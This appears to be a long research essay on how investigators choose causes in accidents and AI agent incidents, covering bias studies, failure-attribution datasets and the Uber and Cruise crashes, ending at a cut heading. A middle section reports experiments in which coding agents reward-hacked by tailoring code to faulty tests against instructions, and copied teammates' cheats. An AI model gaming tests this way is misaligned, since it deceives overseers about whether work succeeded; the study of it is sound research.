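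Occupational Health & Safety's *Cognitive Bias in OHS Investigation* (2024) describes an experiment on whether investigators' choice of next step depends on who suggests it. Forty professional investigators imagined leading an inquiry into a boat that had taken on water and sunk, killing its operator. Two officers, one with a background in industry and the other in public safety, such as policing, each proposed a way to find out where the water had come from. The researchers swapped the proposals between the officers for half of the participants, and 26 of the 40 chose the industry officer's proposal.

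This is weak evidence of bias. If investigators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8 percent of the time. The researchers had also predicted a different result, that investigators would favour an officer who shared their background. And when two proposals are equally good, it is sensible to follow the colleague who knows more about the workplace. Doing so is a risk in AI incidents because the person who knows most about an agent often works for the company that built it, and may suggest looking elsewhere for causes.

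The forms that investigators fill in can also affect what they examine. *An illusion of objectivity in workplace investigation* (2019) tested a common checklist on which investigators mark the substandard actions and conditions that contributed to an accident. Professionals and students first read a file in which a worker, the equipment or neither had an unsafe history. They then searched a database of evidence and recorded the causes either on the checklist or in their own words. Those who used the checklist identified the causes less accurately and assigned more of the cause to the worker. Professionals who used it also looked at fewer pieces of evidence. With or without the checklist, the unsafe history influenced participants' conclusions even though they could search for evidence.

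The database search resembles the review of an AI incident more than the other experiments do. An agent can log thousands of steps, too many for a reviewer to read closely, so most reviewers will search for particular commands or look at the steps just before the harm. A form that encourages them to stop early could do more damage than it did in the experiment. If the form has a box for "agent error", the reviewer can probably fill it in after reading a single command.

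Some kinds of evidence also make certain contributing factors easier to find. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking* reports that hospital investigators frequently rely only on staff interviews and documents, which easily show what individuals did. They less often observe or simulate the work, which could show how staff normally do it. A third of the recommendations were to review existing policies or educate staff.

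Logs are likely to have a similar effect, with the agent in place of the hospital staff. In the data loss, the log would record the time of the delete command to the second. It might also show which key the agent used, but probably not why the engineer had granted such broad access or why the vendor kept backups on the same storage. The reviewer would have to ask the engineer and the vendor. Even a reviewer with no inclination to blame the agent could therefore write a report mostly about the agent.

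### Manuals and the stop rule

Many investigators follow a manual, and every manual rests on assumptions about how accidents happen. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined these assumptions in eight manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. As the title suggests, the assumptions help determine what an investigation finds. Suppose one manual treats an accident as a chain of events, and another treats it as a failure of safeguards. Reviewers using them could write different but accurate reports on the same incident. A reviewer using the first would quickly reach the agent's delete command, while one using the second would look for missing protection and find the broad key and the shared storage.

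An investigator's profession may have a similar influence. Svenson, Lekberg and Johansson (1999) argue in *On perspective, expertise and differences in accident analyses* that accident analyses should combine several disciplines. For an AI incident, that might mean including both someone who understands access control and someone who understands the model.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008) estimates that investigation methods typically lag behind social and technological developments by 20 years or more. If the same holds for AI agents, reviewers will be using methods designed for machines that follow fixed instructions and for people they can interview.

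An article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) argues that real workplaces are too complex for investigators to reason backwards from effects to causes, as most accident analyses assume they can. Agents add a further difficulty because many do not respond the same way every time. If an agent deleted the wrong database after an ambiguous instruction, the log does not show whether the agent would usually have handled that instruction correctly.

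*The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, by Carl Rollenhagen and colleagues, surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. Respondents differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. Most thought their investigations were free from pressure to go in a particular direction, though people may not notice subtle pressure or want to admit to it. They considered staffing rather scarce and spent comparatively little time on recommendations. They also made too little use of existing risk analyses and audits. After the data loss, an old audit might show that someone had already warned the company about broad access keys, which the agent's log would not reveal.

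Even a well-staffed investigation has to stop somewhere. For example, an agent might mistake a live database for a test copy because the two have similar names, and they might have similar names because no team is responsible for naming databases. A reviewer could then ask why the company never assigned that responsibility. Rasmussen's *Event analysis and the problem of causality* argues that the cause investigators identify depends on a practical "stop-rule" for ending the analysis. They tend to stop once they reach something familiar that they know how to fix.

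The stop rule affects the list of contributing factors before anyone selects a cause from it. If a reviewer stops at the similar names, the report will not mention that nobody was responsible for naming, however abnormal that was. Specialists may also list different factors, because each stops at what is familiar.

Stopping at a fixable cause is sensible in principle, since a company gains little from naming causes that nobody can change. But reviewers may consider only what their own organisation can fix. The software company cannot redesign the vendor's storage, so its reviewer might never ask how the vendor made backups, even though the company could buy separate backups elsewhere.

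AI agents may make the stop rule less predictable. A hurried reviewer may accept the familiar explanation that "the model made a mistake", which could leave the report very shallow. But that explanation offers no fix if nobody knows why the model confused the two databases. A reviewer who insists on finding something fixable would have to look beyond the agent, and in the data loss would soon reach the access key. The resulting report could be more useful than one that blames a human operator, where the reviewer might stop at the operator's error because a company can at least tell an operator to be more careful.

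### What counts of human error can show

Richard Holden's 2009 review of NTSB findings on major airline crashes showed that investigators named people among the causes in nearly every case, and as the only cause in most of them. The US crash survey also pointed overwhelmingly to people, but the NTSB investigators were giving an official probable cause.

A high count of human error findings does not in itself show that investigators are biased. People fly, maintain and direct aircraft, so nearly every crash would have been avoided if somebody had acted differently. Showing bias would require an independent measure of how much people contributed, which accident reports do not contain. Reports that list people as the only cause are stronger evidence of bias, because the aircraft's design or the crew's training will often have contributed as well. Counts in a database of AI incidents would be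 just as hard to interpret. Every incident in it involves an AI system, so a high share of "AI error" could reflect how the incidents entered the database. The share of reports that list the AI as the only contributor would be more useful.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Knowing how an incident ended can distort an investigator's judgment in two ways that are separate from causal selection. One is hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He didn't tell some of them how it had ended, and he told each of the others that one of four possible endings was the true one. He then asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People rated an ending as more likely if he had told them it happened, even when he asked them to answer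 as if they did not know.

Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to judge decisions such as a surgeon's choice to perform a risky operation. The patient's condition and the risks were the same in each version, but the patient survived in one and died in the other. Participants judged the decision better when the patient survived, although the surgeon could not have known the result in advance.

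A reviewer of the data loss shows hindsight bias by insisting that anyone could have foreseen what the broad key would lead to. Outcome bias would lead the same reviewer to criticise the engineer more harshly than if a backup had saved the records. Both biases affect how the reviewer judges the engineer's decision, but they do not determine whether the reviewer names the engineer, the agent or the vendor as the cause. A reviewer could judge the risk accurately and the decision fairly, and still select the engineer as the cause because the key broke company policy. The biases can reinforce one another, however, since an engineer who seems to have ignored an obvious danger is also easier to imagine acting differently.

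*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) tested outcome bias in hospital investigations. The 212 participants included 41 patient safety experts, most of whom had carried out at least ten investigations. Each participant read about three incidents based on real ones and the findings of an investigation. One incident ended with little or no harm, one with severe harm and one with death, and the researchers varied which incident had which ending.

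Participants rated how responsible the staff were for causing each incident on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was slightly higher when the patient died (3.25) than when there was little or no harm (2.99). Participants who had been victims of an incident, or whose close relatives had, gave ratings about half a point higher whatever the outcome. Harm had a larger effect on how important participants thought an investigation was, raising the average rating from 4.09 to 4.73.

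Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias but does not remove it. Their data show more clearly that experts hold staff less responsible in general. Those with a clinical background averaged 2.82, compared with 3.67 for the public. Six of 41 experts chose a punitive recommendation when there was little or no harm, and 10 did when the patient died. That increase of about 10 percentage points is close to the 9 points found among the public, but it amounts to only four people.

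The study cannot measure hindsight bias because no group judged the same events without knowing that something had gone wrong. Participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, whatever happened to the patient. They may have done so because they all knew that something had gone wrong.

Outcome bias should carry over to AI agents with little change, because it depends on how much harm was done, not on who acted. If the vendor had kept a separate backup, the agent's command and the engineer's key would have been the same, but the company might have restored the records within an hour and never held a review. The agent and the key could then have remained unchanged until the next incident. Logs make such near misses easier to detect than in a hospital, where somebody usually has to report them, but only if a company decides they are worth examining.

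Hindsight bias may be easier to check for in AI incidents because a good log preserves what the agent had been shown before it acted, whereas a witness may misremember what seemed likely before an accident. The company may be able to rerun the agent from the same point and count how often it makes the same mistake. But a long log also creates more opportunities for hindsight bias, because a reviewer who knows that a database was lost can search thousands of earlier steps and will probably find at least one that looks like a warning.

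## How far reviewers agree when labelling agent failures

Everyone who reviews an agent log sees the same evidence, so researchers can check directly whether reviewers name the same cause. Since 2025, computer scientists have asked experts to label hundreds of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, mostly to test software that finds faults automatically. The failures are minor, such as a wrong answer to a research question, but the experts face the same problem as a reviewer of the data loss, because a run often contains several mistakes and under most labelling schemes the experts must pick one.

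### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had tried to answer questions that required steps such as searching the web or reading files. Each failure's label gives the agent responsible, the step where it went wrong and a short explanation.

That step has to be a "decisive error". To test a mistake, the annotator imagines replacing it with a correct action, leaves the earlier steps as they were and adjusts the later ones so that they follow correctly. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. When several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues treat the first as the principal cause:

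decisive error = earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success

This rule uses a but-for test to identify candidates, then selects the earliest one. The researchers chose this rule of causal selection before annotation began.

Three experts divided the logs between them and marked each of their labels as certain or uncertain. Each expert was uncertain about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, instead of taking a majority vote. Finally, they checked some of each other's labels and discussed any discrepancies. The work took about 84 hours in total.

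The experts fully agreed only after talking to each other. Just one of them labelled each log at first, so the procedure doesn't measure how often two would have chosen the same step independently. Someone who checks a colleague's label has already seen the answer and may accept it because it seems plausible.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When failures and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click on something that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven of the 14, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. They were developing a debugging method that does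 not depend on such labels, so they had some interest in finding fault with them. Still, their uncertainty about roughly half of the labels they reviewed is reason to doubt the original labelling.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could reproduce the experts' labels. Models were best at naming the agent when shown the whole log at once, with 53.5 percent correct. They were best at finding the step when shown the log one step at a time, but got only 14.2 percent correct, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. Newer methods do better, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3 percent for the agent and 50.0 percent for the step.

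Some of the early failures had more to do with the labels than with the models. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in each log and included a reminder of the annotators' instructions. On one part of the dataset, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the labelled step from 6 to 24 percent. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much the reminder contributed. A mismatch with an uncertain label is not necessarily the model's error, and GPT-5 matched only 7 percent of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered uncertain, compared with 53 percent of those they considered certain.

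*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a reviewer can name the right agent but the wrong step. If a planning agent made thirty decisions, a company that learns only that this agent was at fault does not know which decision to examine.

### What the rule decides in advance

Suppose three agents had carried out the clean-up in the data-loss incident. A planner lists the live database as a test copy, a checker whose job is to catch such mistakes approves the list, and an executor issues the delete command. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the planner made the decisive error.

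Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule to label the 220 failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and count a mistake as recoverable as long as another agent still has the job of catching it. Their annotators would name the checker, whereas a reviewer with the common preference for late events, which Reuter and colleagues found in some of their stories, might name the executor.

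Each answer could be useful. The first identifies the original mistake, the second a failed safeguard, and the third the last chance to stop. But a company counting which of its agents failed most often would get different results under each rule from the same logs.

Suppose that the planner makes two mistakes, either of which would have ruined the task. If an annotator corrected only one, the other would still ruin it, so neither would be decisive, just as neither of the two redundant delete commands passes the but-for test. Zhang and colleagues avoid this gap by telling annotators to put the later steps right too, so correcting the first mistake also corrects the second. The earlier mistake is then always the decisive one. In disjunctive cases like this, some experiments found that people favour the more normal factor, whatever the order.

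The most important restriction is that annotators can assign fault only to agents. In Who&When, every candidate is an action by an agent at a numbered step, so someone annotating the data loss could not select the engineer or the vendor. This makes sense for developers who want to improve their agents, but a company that used the same format to review incidents would find an agent responsible every time.

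Logs can also leave out the information needed to identify a cause. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it had been shown, so a reviewer may not be able to tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When for this reason. In their own tests, giving a model the full record instead of only the outputs raised its accuracy from 17 to 30 percent at identifying the step responsible for a failure and from 54 to 66 percent at identifying the agent.

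Annotators usually imagine the effect of correcting a mistake without testing it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who reads a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. Rerunning the agents with the correction would test whether the mistake mattered. When Ma and colleagues did this, they turned between 18 and 28 percent of failed attempts into successes on their main datasets. They also found that different corrections could each repair the same run, as one would expect if the failure had required several mistakes together. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if acting on it works, and accepts that an effective fix need not correspond to the earliest cause.

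### Agreement on the kind of failure

Reviewers agree more when they only have to say what kind of failure occurred, not which agent or step caused it. Cemri and Pan (2025) developed MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or the system, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Annotators can mark several kinds in one run.

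Their agreement is usually expressed as a kappa score, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each report a certain kind of failure in 10 percent of runs and agree on 95 percent of runs. By chance they would agree on 82 percent, because both usually answer "no". Their kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.72.

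MAST's annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, but only after several rounds of comparing their labels on 15 runs and refining the definitions. On systems not used in those rounds, kappa was 0.79, which is still high and is a better guide to how well annotators would agree on new incidents. An AI annotator reached 0.77.

Reviewers who agree on a label may still disagree on the cause. In the data loss with three agents, two reviewers could both mark "inadequate checking", one because the checker approved a bad list and the other because the executor never asked for confirmation, and they would then fix different agents. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* also quotes the work on MAST, which says that failures of checking "appear frequently even in successful runs". Marking such a failure therefore establishes that it was present, but not that the run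 would have succeeded without it.

Agreement on individual steps can be much lower. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experienced AI engineers independently examined every step of 289 runs and marked any that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2 percent, two marked 27.8 percent, and only one marked 56.1 percent. So when one engineer marked a step, any given colleague had also marked it only about 48 percent of the time.

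In and colleagues attribute this disagreement to analysts' different ideas of how the agents should have proceeded. In one of their examples, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first, so sees the decision to start by writing code as the failure. Another analyst accepts that decision and finds the failure elsewhere. Reviewers of the data loss could disagree for the same reason.

The figures for MAST and for these engineers are not directly comparable. The engineers' percentages leave out all the steps that nobody marked, which a kappa score would count as agreement. The engineers could also mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict engineer and a lenient one would differ even if they ranked the steps identically. They also had no guidance on what a correct run looked like, a deliberate choice by In and colleagues.

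Chen and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, because the same annotators labelled both the agent and the step in the same logs. Before any discussion, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, a modest gap. With a shared rule, annotators apparently agree reasonably well even on the step, but reviewers who must each decide what should have happened often disagree. Incident reviewers usually have to decide this for themselves, unless their organisation has told them which rule to apply.

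Reviewers sometimes disagree because they work for different parties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts MAST to agents that act for different people or companies, and finds that the same act can be a failure for one party and faithful service to another. Suppose the software company's agent had asked the vendor's agent where the backups were, and the vendor's agent had refused to say. If the company's reviewers all marked this as a failure to share information, and the vendor's reviewers all marked it as an agent following its instructions, each group would have a perfect kappa despite disagreeing with the other.

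### When one agent's failure depends on another's

Naming a single responsible agent makes most sense if that agent would have failed whichever agents it worked with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how wrong that assumption can be. In 17 experiments, agents wrote code for problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Some cheated anyway by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected.

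When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams where agents could read each other's earlier submissions, 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" then cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Nobody planted the first cheats, so part of the difference could be due to the problems themselves, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat may also tempt the next.

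Vaid removed this difficulty in another experiment by planting the cheats. The table shows the share of agents that cheated. The last column divides the increase by the final rate, which gives the share of cheats that would not have happened without the teammate's cheat, assuming that seeing a cheat never deterred an agent from cheating.

| Model | No cheat in view | One accepted cheat in view | Cheats that depended on the teammate's |
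|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |

The teammate's cheat passes the but-for test about nine times in ten for gpt-4.1, but only slightly more than half the time for gpt-5.6-luna. A reviewer with a single gpt-5.6-luna log can't tell whether the cheat passes the test in that run, because the log would look the same either way: one agent cheats, a second agent reads the submission, and the second agent cheats.

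The model with the 44 percent rate cheated only 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When single agents were given that sentence but saw no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence. Whoever wrote the sentence therefore contributed to many of the cheats, as did whoever let a faulty test into the task.

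The agents' own tendencies mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Choosing that model instead of the others would therefore have prevented the cheating. Correcting the test would also have prevented it, as would removing the sentence or the teammate's cheat in many cases. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated, so the "accepted" label does not fully explain the cheating.

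A reviewer who followed the decisive-error rule would probably name the first agent to cheat. The experiments on norms suggest that an ordinary reader would also choose one of the cheating agents, because each had broken an explicit rule and whoever wrote the sentence had done nothing unusual. These are predictions, because Vaid did not ask anyone to name a cause. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. We don't know how often real teams of agents produce a first cheat, but when they do, if reviewers blame only the agent caught last, their report would leave out most of what a company could change.

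### Cause fields in incident databases

Public databases collect AI incidents from many organisations, and readers want to know what share of them the AI caused. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main databases work. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and the OECD's monitor searches reputable news media. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents with a causal taxonomy that records whether a human or an AI was the cause, whether the harm was intentional, and when it arose.

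The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, including MIT's, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme records technical causes and has coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential", so readers can see where the coder was guessing. Nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so a percentage from one of them applies only to the incidents that someone chose to code.

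A field that asks whether a human or an AI was the cause also forces coders to choose. Someone coding the data loss would have to pick the agent or the engineer, or use a residual category. Before relying on the field, a reader should look for a measure of how often independent coders agree.

A larger problem would remain even if coders agreed perfectly, because they often work from press reports in which a journalist has already selected a cause. For example, 100 incidents might each have required both an AI's error and a manager's decision. If journalists present the AI as the cause in 80 of them, perhaps because its behaviour was more unusual, careful coders will record "AI" 80 times. Their kappa could be 1, but the 80 percent would reflect how journalists choose causes. AI errors and managers' decisions each contributed to all 100 incidents.

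A form that let coders record several contributors would help only if the articles mentioned them. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident are often spread across cloud providers, partner companies and developers, and that no single party can see them all. A journalist who learns about the data loss from an angry customer may never hear about the vendor's storage. Several articles may also rely on the same company statement, in which case they are not separate confirmations.

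Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. If journalists became used to AI errors and started writing about careless managers instead, the share of incidents that coders attribute to humans would rise even if the incidents had not changed. Researchers could measure this effect by coding the same incidents twice, once from press reports and once from internal records, and comparing the results.

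### Language models as reviewers

Investigators already use AI to read agent transcripts that are too long for people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this in 2026. A model may select causes the way people do, because it was trained on human writing, which is full of that pattern. It might still avoid the pattern, since it does not get tired and has no colleague to protect.

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared language models with people on 144 causal stories from psychology papers, including many about broken rules. They asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each story and classified the majority's answer as yes, no or ambiguous. GPT-4 came closest to people among the models tested, but matched them on only 43.1 percent of the stories. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35 percent. They also estimated how strongly factors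 such as broken rules and causal structure influenced the answers, and the estimates for models were quite different from those for people.

A model can agree little with people and still be just as biased. It may ignore an irrelevant dress code but be influenced by an equally irrelevant detail that no psychologist has thought to test. The models in that study are also several generations old.

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, treat the human answers as the goal. They built a set of 1,093 stories, most of which GPT-4o adapted from stories in earlier experiments. Their method guides a model towards the answers people give, partly by having it determine whether an event violated a norm, and it consistently brought models closer to human judgments. That is useful for predicting how the public will read a report,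 but a company that used such a model to investigate incidents might automate the bias it hoped to avoid.

Tests on agent logs use newer models, and some results resemble the human preference for late events. In one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the model they used identified 8 percent of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19 percent of those in the middle third and 52 percent of those in the last third. However, early planning mistakes may simply be harder to see until something goes wrong, and accuracy was fairly stable across the run in the other two systems.

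*MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges could also disagree with each other about the detailed cause of a failure, even with identical inputs and definitions. In and colleagues found that answers from different models differed considerably more than repeated answers from one model. Asking the same model three times is therefore a weak check, like asking three reviewers with the same training. A combination of models from different developers matched the engineers' rankings better than any single model did.

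In and colleagues argue that models seemed bad at this task only because earlier tests accepted a single answer. Their results partly support this. The best model's ranking of the steps in longer runs scored 0.44 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the engineers, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. That is far better than chance, but a model with this score could still overlook a step that all three engineers had marked.

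The clearest evidence of unreliability comes from models trained to find faults. Who&When Pro, a successor to the original dataset, contains 12,326 failures that its creators made by inserting one known error into each run. Every failure therefore has a known cause, but only one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that models trained on Who&When Pro's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points on runs of one agent system. The trained models had learned that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. When the researchers added more reasoning about the task after that step, the trained models' accuracy fell by up to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9.

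A reviewer that changes its answer because of such an addition fails the test that it should name the same cause when only irrelevant details change. Researchers could use the same method to check whether a model shows the human pattern. They could give it two versions of the data loss log that differ only in whether the engineer had skipped the course on expense claims, and see whether it blames the engineer more often in one. A model can read each version without remembering the other, so it would not try to keep its two answers consistent.

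## Published findings on earlier incidents with shared causes

A published investigation shows which contributing factor its writers put first and which they put lower or left out, but the same wording could come from a bias, a legal duty or a narrow brief. Researchers can't tell which by running an experiment, where they could change one detail of a story or a log and see whether people name a different cause. Famous incidents are also a poor guide to how often investigators make a particular choice, since many became famous because people argued about their causes.

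### A test car and its operator in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then switched repeatedly between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each switch discarded the record of her earlier movements, so the software failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to then delay braking for one second, in case of a false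 alarm, and to rely on the operator. It sounded no alert until that second was over. The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking during tests, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With the automatic braking on, the car missed her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

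In its standard format, the NTSB gives the "probable cause" in one sentence and lists contributing factors in later ones. Here it gave the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to monitor "the driving environment" and the car's automation because her phone distracted her. The table shows where it placed the other contributors.

| Contributor | Place in the NTSB's conclusions |
|---|---|
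| Operator's failure to watch the road | Probable cause |
| Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency | Contributing |
| Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, apparently impaired by drugs | Further contributing factor |
| Arizona's weak oversight of testing | Further contributing factor |
| Software's failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path | Findings only |
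| Uber's decisions to switch off Volvo's braking and to stop using a second operator | Findings only |
| Lack of federal safety standards for automated driving | Findings only |
| Brick pattern on the median that looked like a footpath | Absent |

The brick pattern is only a possible contributor, because investigators could not establish how Herzberg reached the median. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

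The experiments on broken rules would predict the NTSB's first choice. The operator had ignored Uber's ban on phones and an Arizona law against watching screens while driving, whereas the software had suppressed braking as Uber intended. The choice also matches Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more when a human and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes. But Herzberg had broken Arizona law too, and the NTSB listed her after Uber, even though no federal safety standard existed for Uber to break. A preference for naming rule-breakers therefore explains only part of the ranking.

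The NTSB's probable-cause sentence names only the operator's distraction by her phone, even though the NTSB didn't consider such distraction rare. It calls it "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people relax when a machine usually works. The operator spent 34 percent of the time while the car was moving looking down towards her phone. The NTSB also found that Uber's safety culture had contributed to her distraction. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely checked the footage. Visual Expert calls this ranking of causes "highly surprising" because the NTSB accepted that people are bad at monitoring automation.

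The NTSB's legal duty to establish a cause or probable cause is part of an innocent explanation for naming a single cause. However, the duty does not require the NTSB to choose only one, and the report describes the task as determining "the probable causes" of accidents.

The evidence is a better defence. The operator had a clear view of Herzberg for all 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She is therefore a poor example of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which people blame an operator who had little control. The case against the disabled brakes was also strong, but Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. A British research group's track test gave broadly similar results.

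Although the report names the operator first, none of its six recommendations concerns what individual operators should do. Two went to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber. The report is therefore more complete than its first sentence suggests, though readers have to reach the findings to see this.

Even members of the board emphasised different causes. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he describes the failures of the operator and the software as "symptoms of a deeper problem". Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation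 Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019) reports that the board nevertheless adopted the probable cause without amendment at the same meeting. Someone who heard only Sumwalt would probably name Uber as the cause, rather than the operator named in the board's formal statement.

In 2026, the NTSB was investigating a collision between a Waymo automated car and a student, and it again planned to determine a probable cause and issue recommendations.

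### The hit-and-run before the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the path of a Nissan. Its driver hit her without braking, then fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

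In a filing with California regulators, Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told regulators and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash. Exponent wrote that it was "not possible to assign a single root cause to this incident" and considered the collision separately from the dragging.

Exponent attributed the Cruise car's collision with the pedestrian to the Nissan throwing her into its path. It listed the Cruise software's failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor. It found that the root cause of the dragging was the software's wrong conclusion that the car had hit something with its side, which triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop,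 but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane.

Separating the collision from the dragging makes the but-for test much more informative. Without the Nissan driver's act, neither would have happened. If the software had correctly identified the impact as frontal, the car would still have hit the pedestrian but would probably not have dragged her. Someone who asks only who caused "the accident" could name the Nissan driver and overlook the dragging, which is the harm Cruise could most clearly have prevented.

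The police considered the Nissan driver "most at fault" and cited both the driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations. Results from experiments on causal supersession imply that a violation as serious as the driver's would make the Cruise car seem less of a cause. Cruise's public account did treat the car as less of a cause, but the company's internal messages suggest that this was more deliberate than a bias in judgment.

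The first news stories and a fire department statement had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, so Cruise had good reason to correct them. One executive complained that the company was afraid to release "an exonerating video", and later proposed opening its meetings with regulators with a clip that would "establish clear fault of human driver". By the next morning, senior leaders knew about the dragging but decided not to update their public statement. Naming the Nissan driver had only been selective, but staff also kept telling reporters, falsely, that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

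After interviewing 88 people and reviewing more than 205,000 documents, Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders had been "fixated on correcting the inaccurate media narrative", but did not find that they had set out to mislead regulators. Few investigations offer so much evidence of why a company emphasised one cause. The messages don't rule out an unconscious preference for naming the rule-breaker as the cause, but the company's concern for its reputation is enough to explain what it did.

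A later summary by Cruise is more complete, since it describes the dragging and the map error, but it still differs from Exponent's analysis in ways that favour the company. It says the car "unavoidably struck her", while Exponent wrote only that the collision "may not have been avoidable". It omits the software's failure to anticipate the pedestrian's movement into the lane, and Exponent's view that an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and would not have driven on.

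The two investigations also had gaps. Koopman (2024) notes that much of Quinn Emanuel's report concerns "who knew what, and who said what to whom, when". Quinn Emanuel left the safety of Cruise's cars and operations to engineers, while Exponent's brief excluded a review of Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. Neither could therefore reach conclusions about the organisation like those the NTSB reached about Uber. These limits explain the omission without implying bias by the investigators, though Cruise had commissioned both of them. The lack of criticism of Cruise's safety culture in the technical analysis does not show that the culture was sound.

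### A sell order in a nervous market

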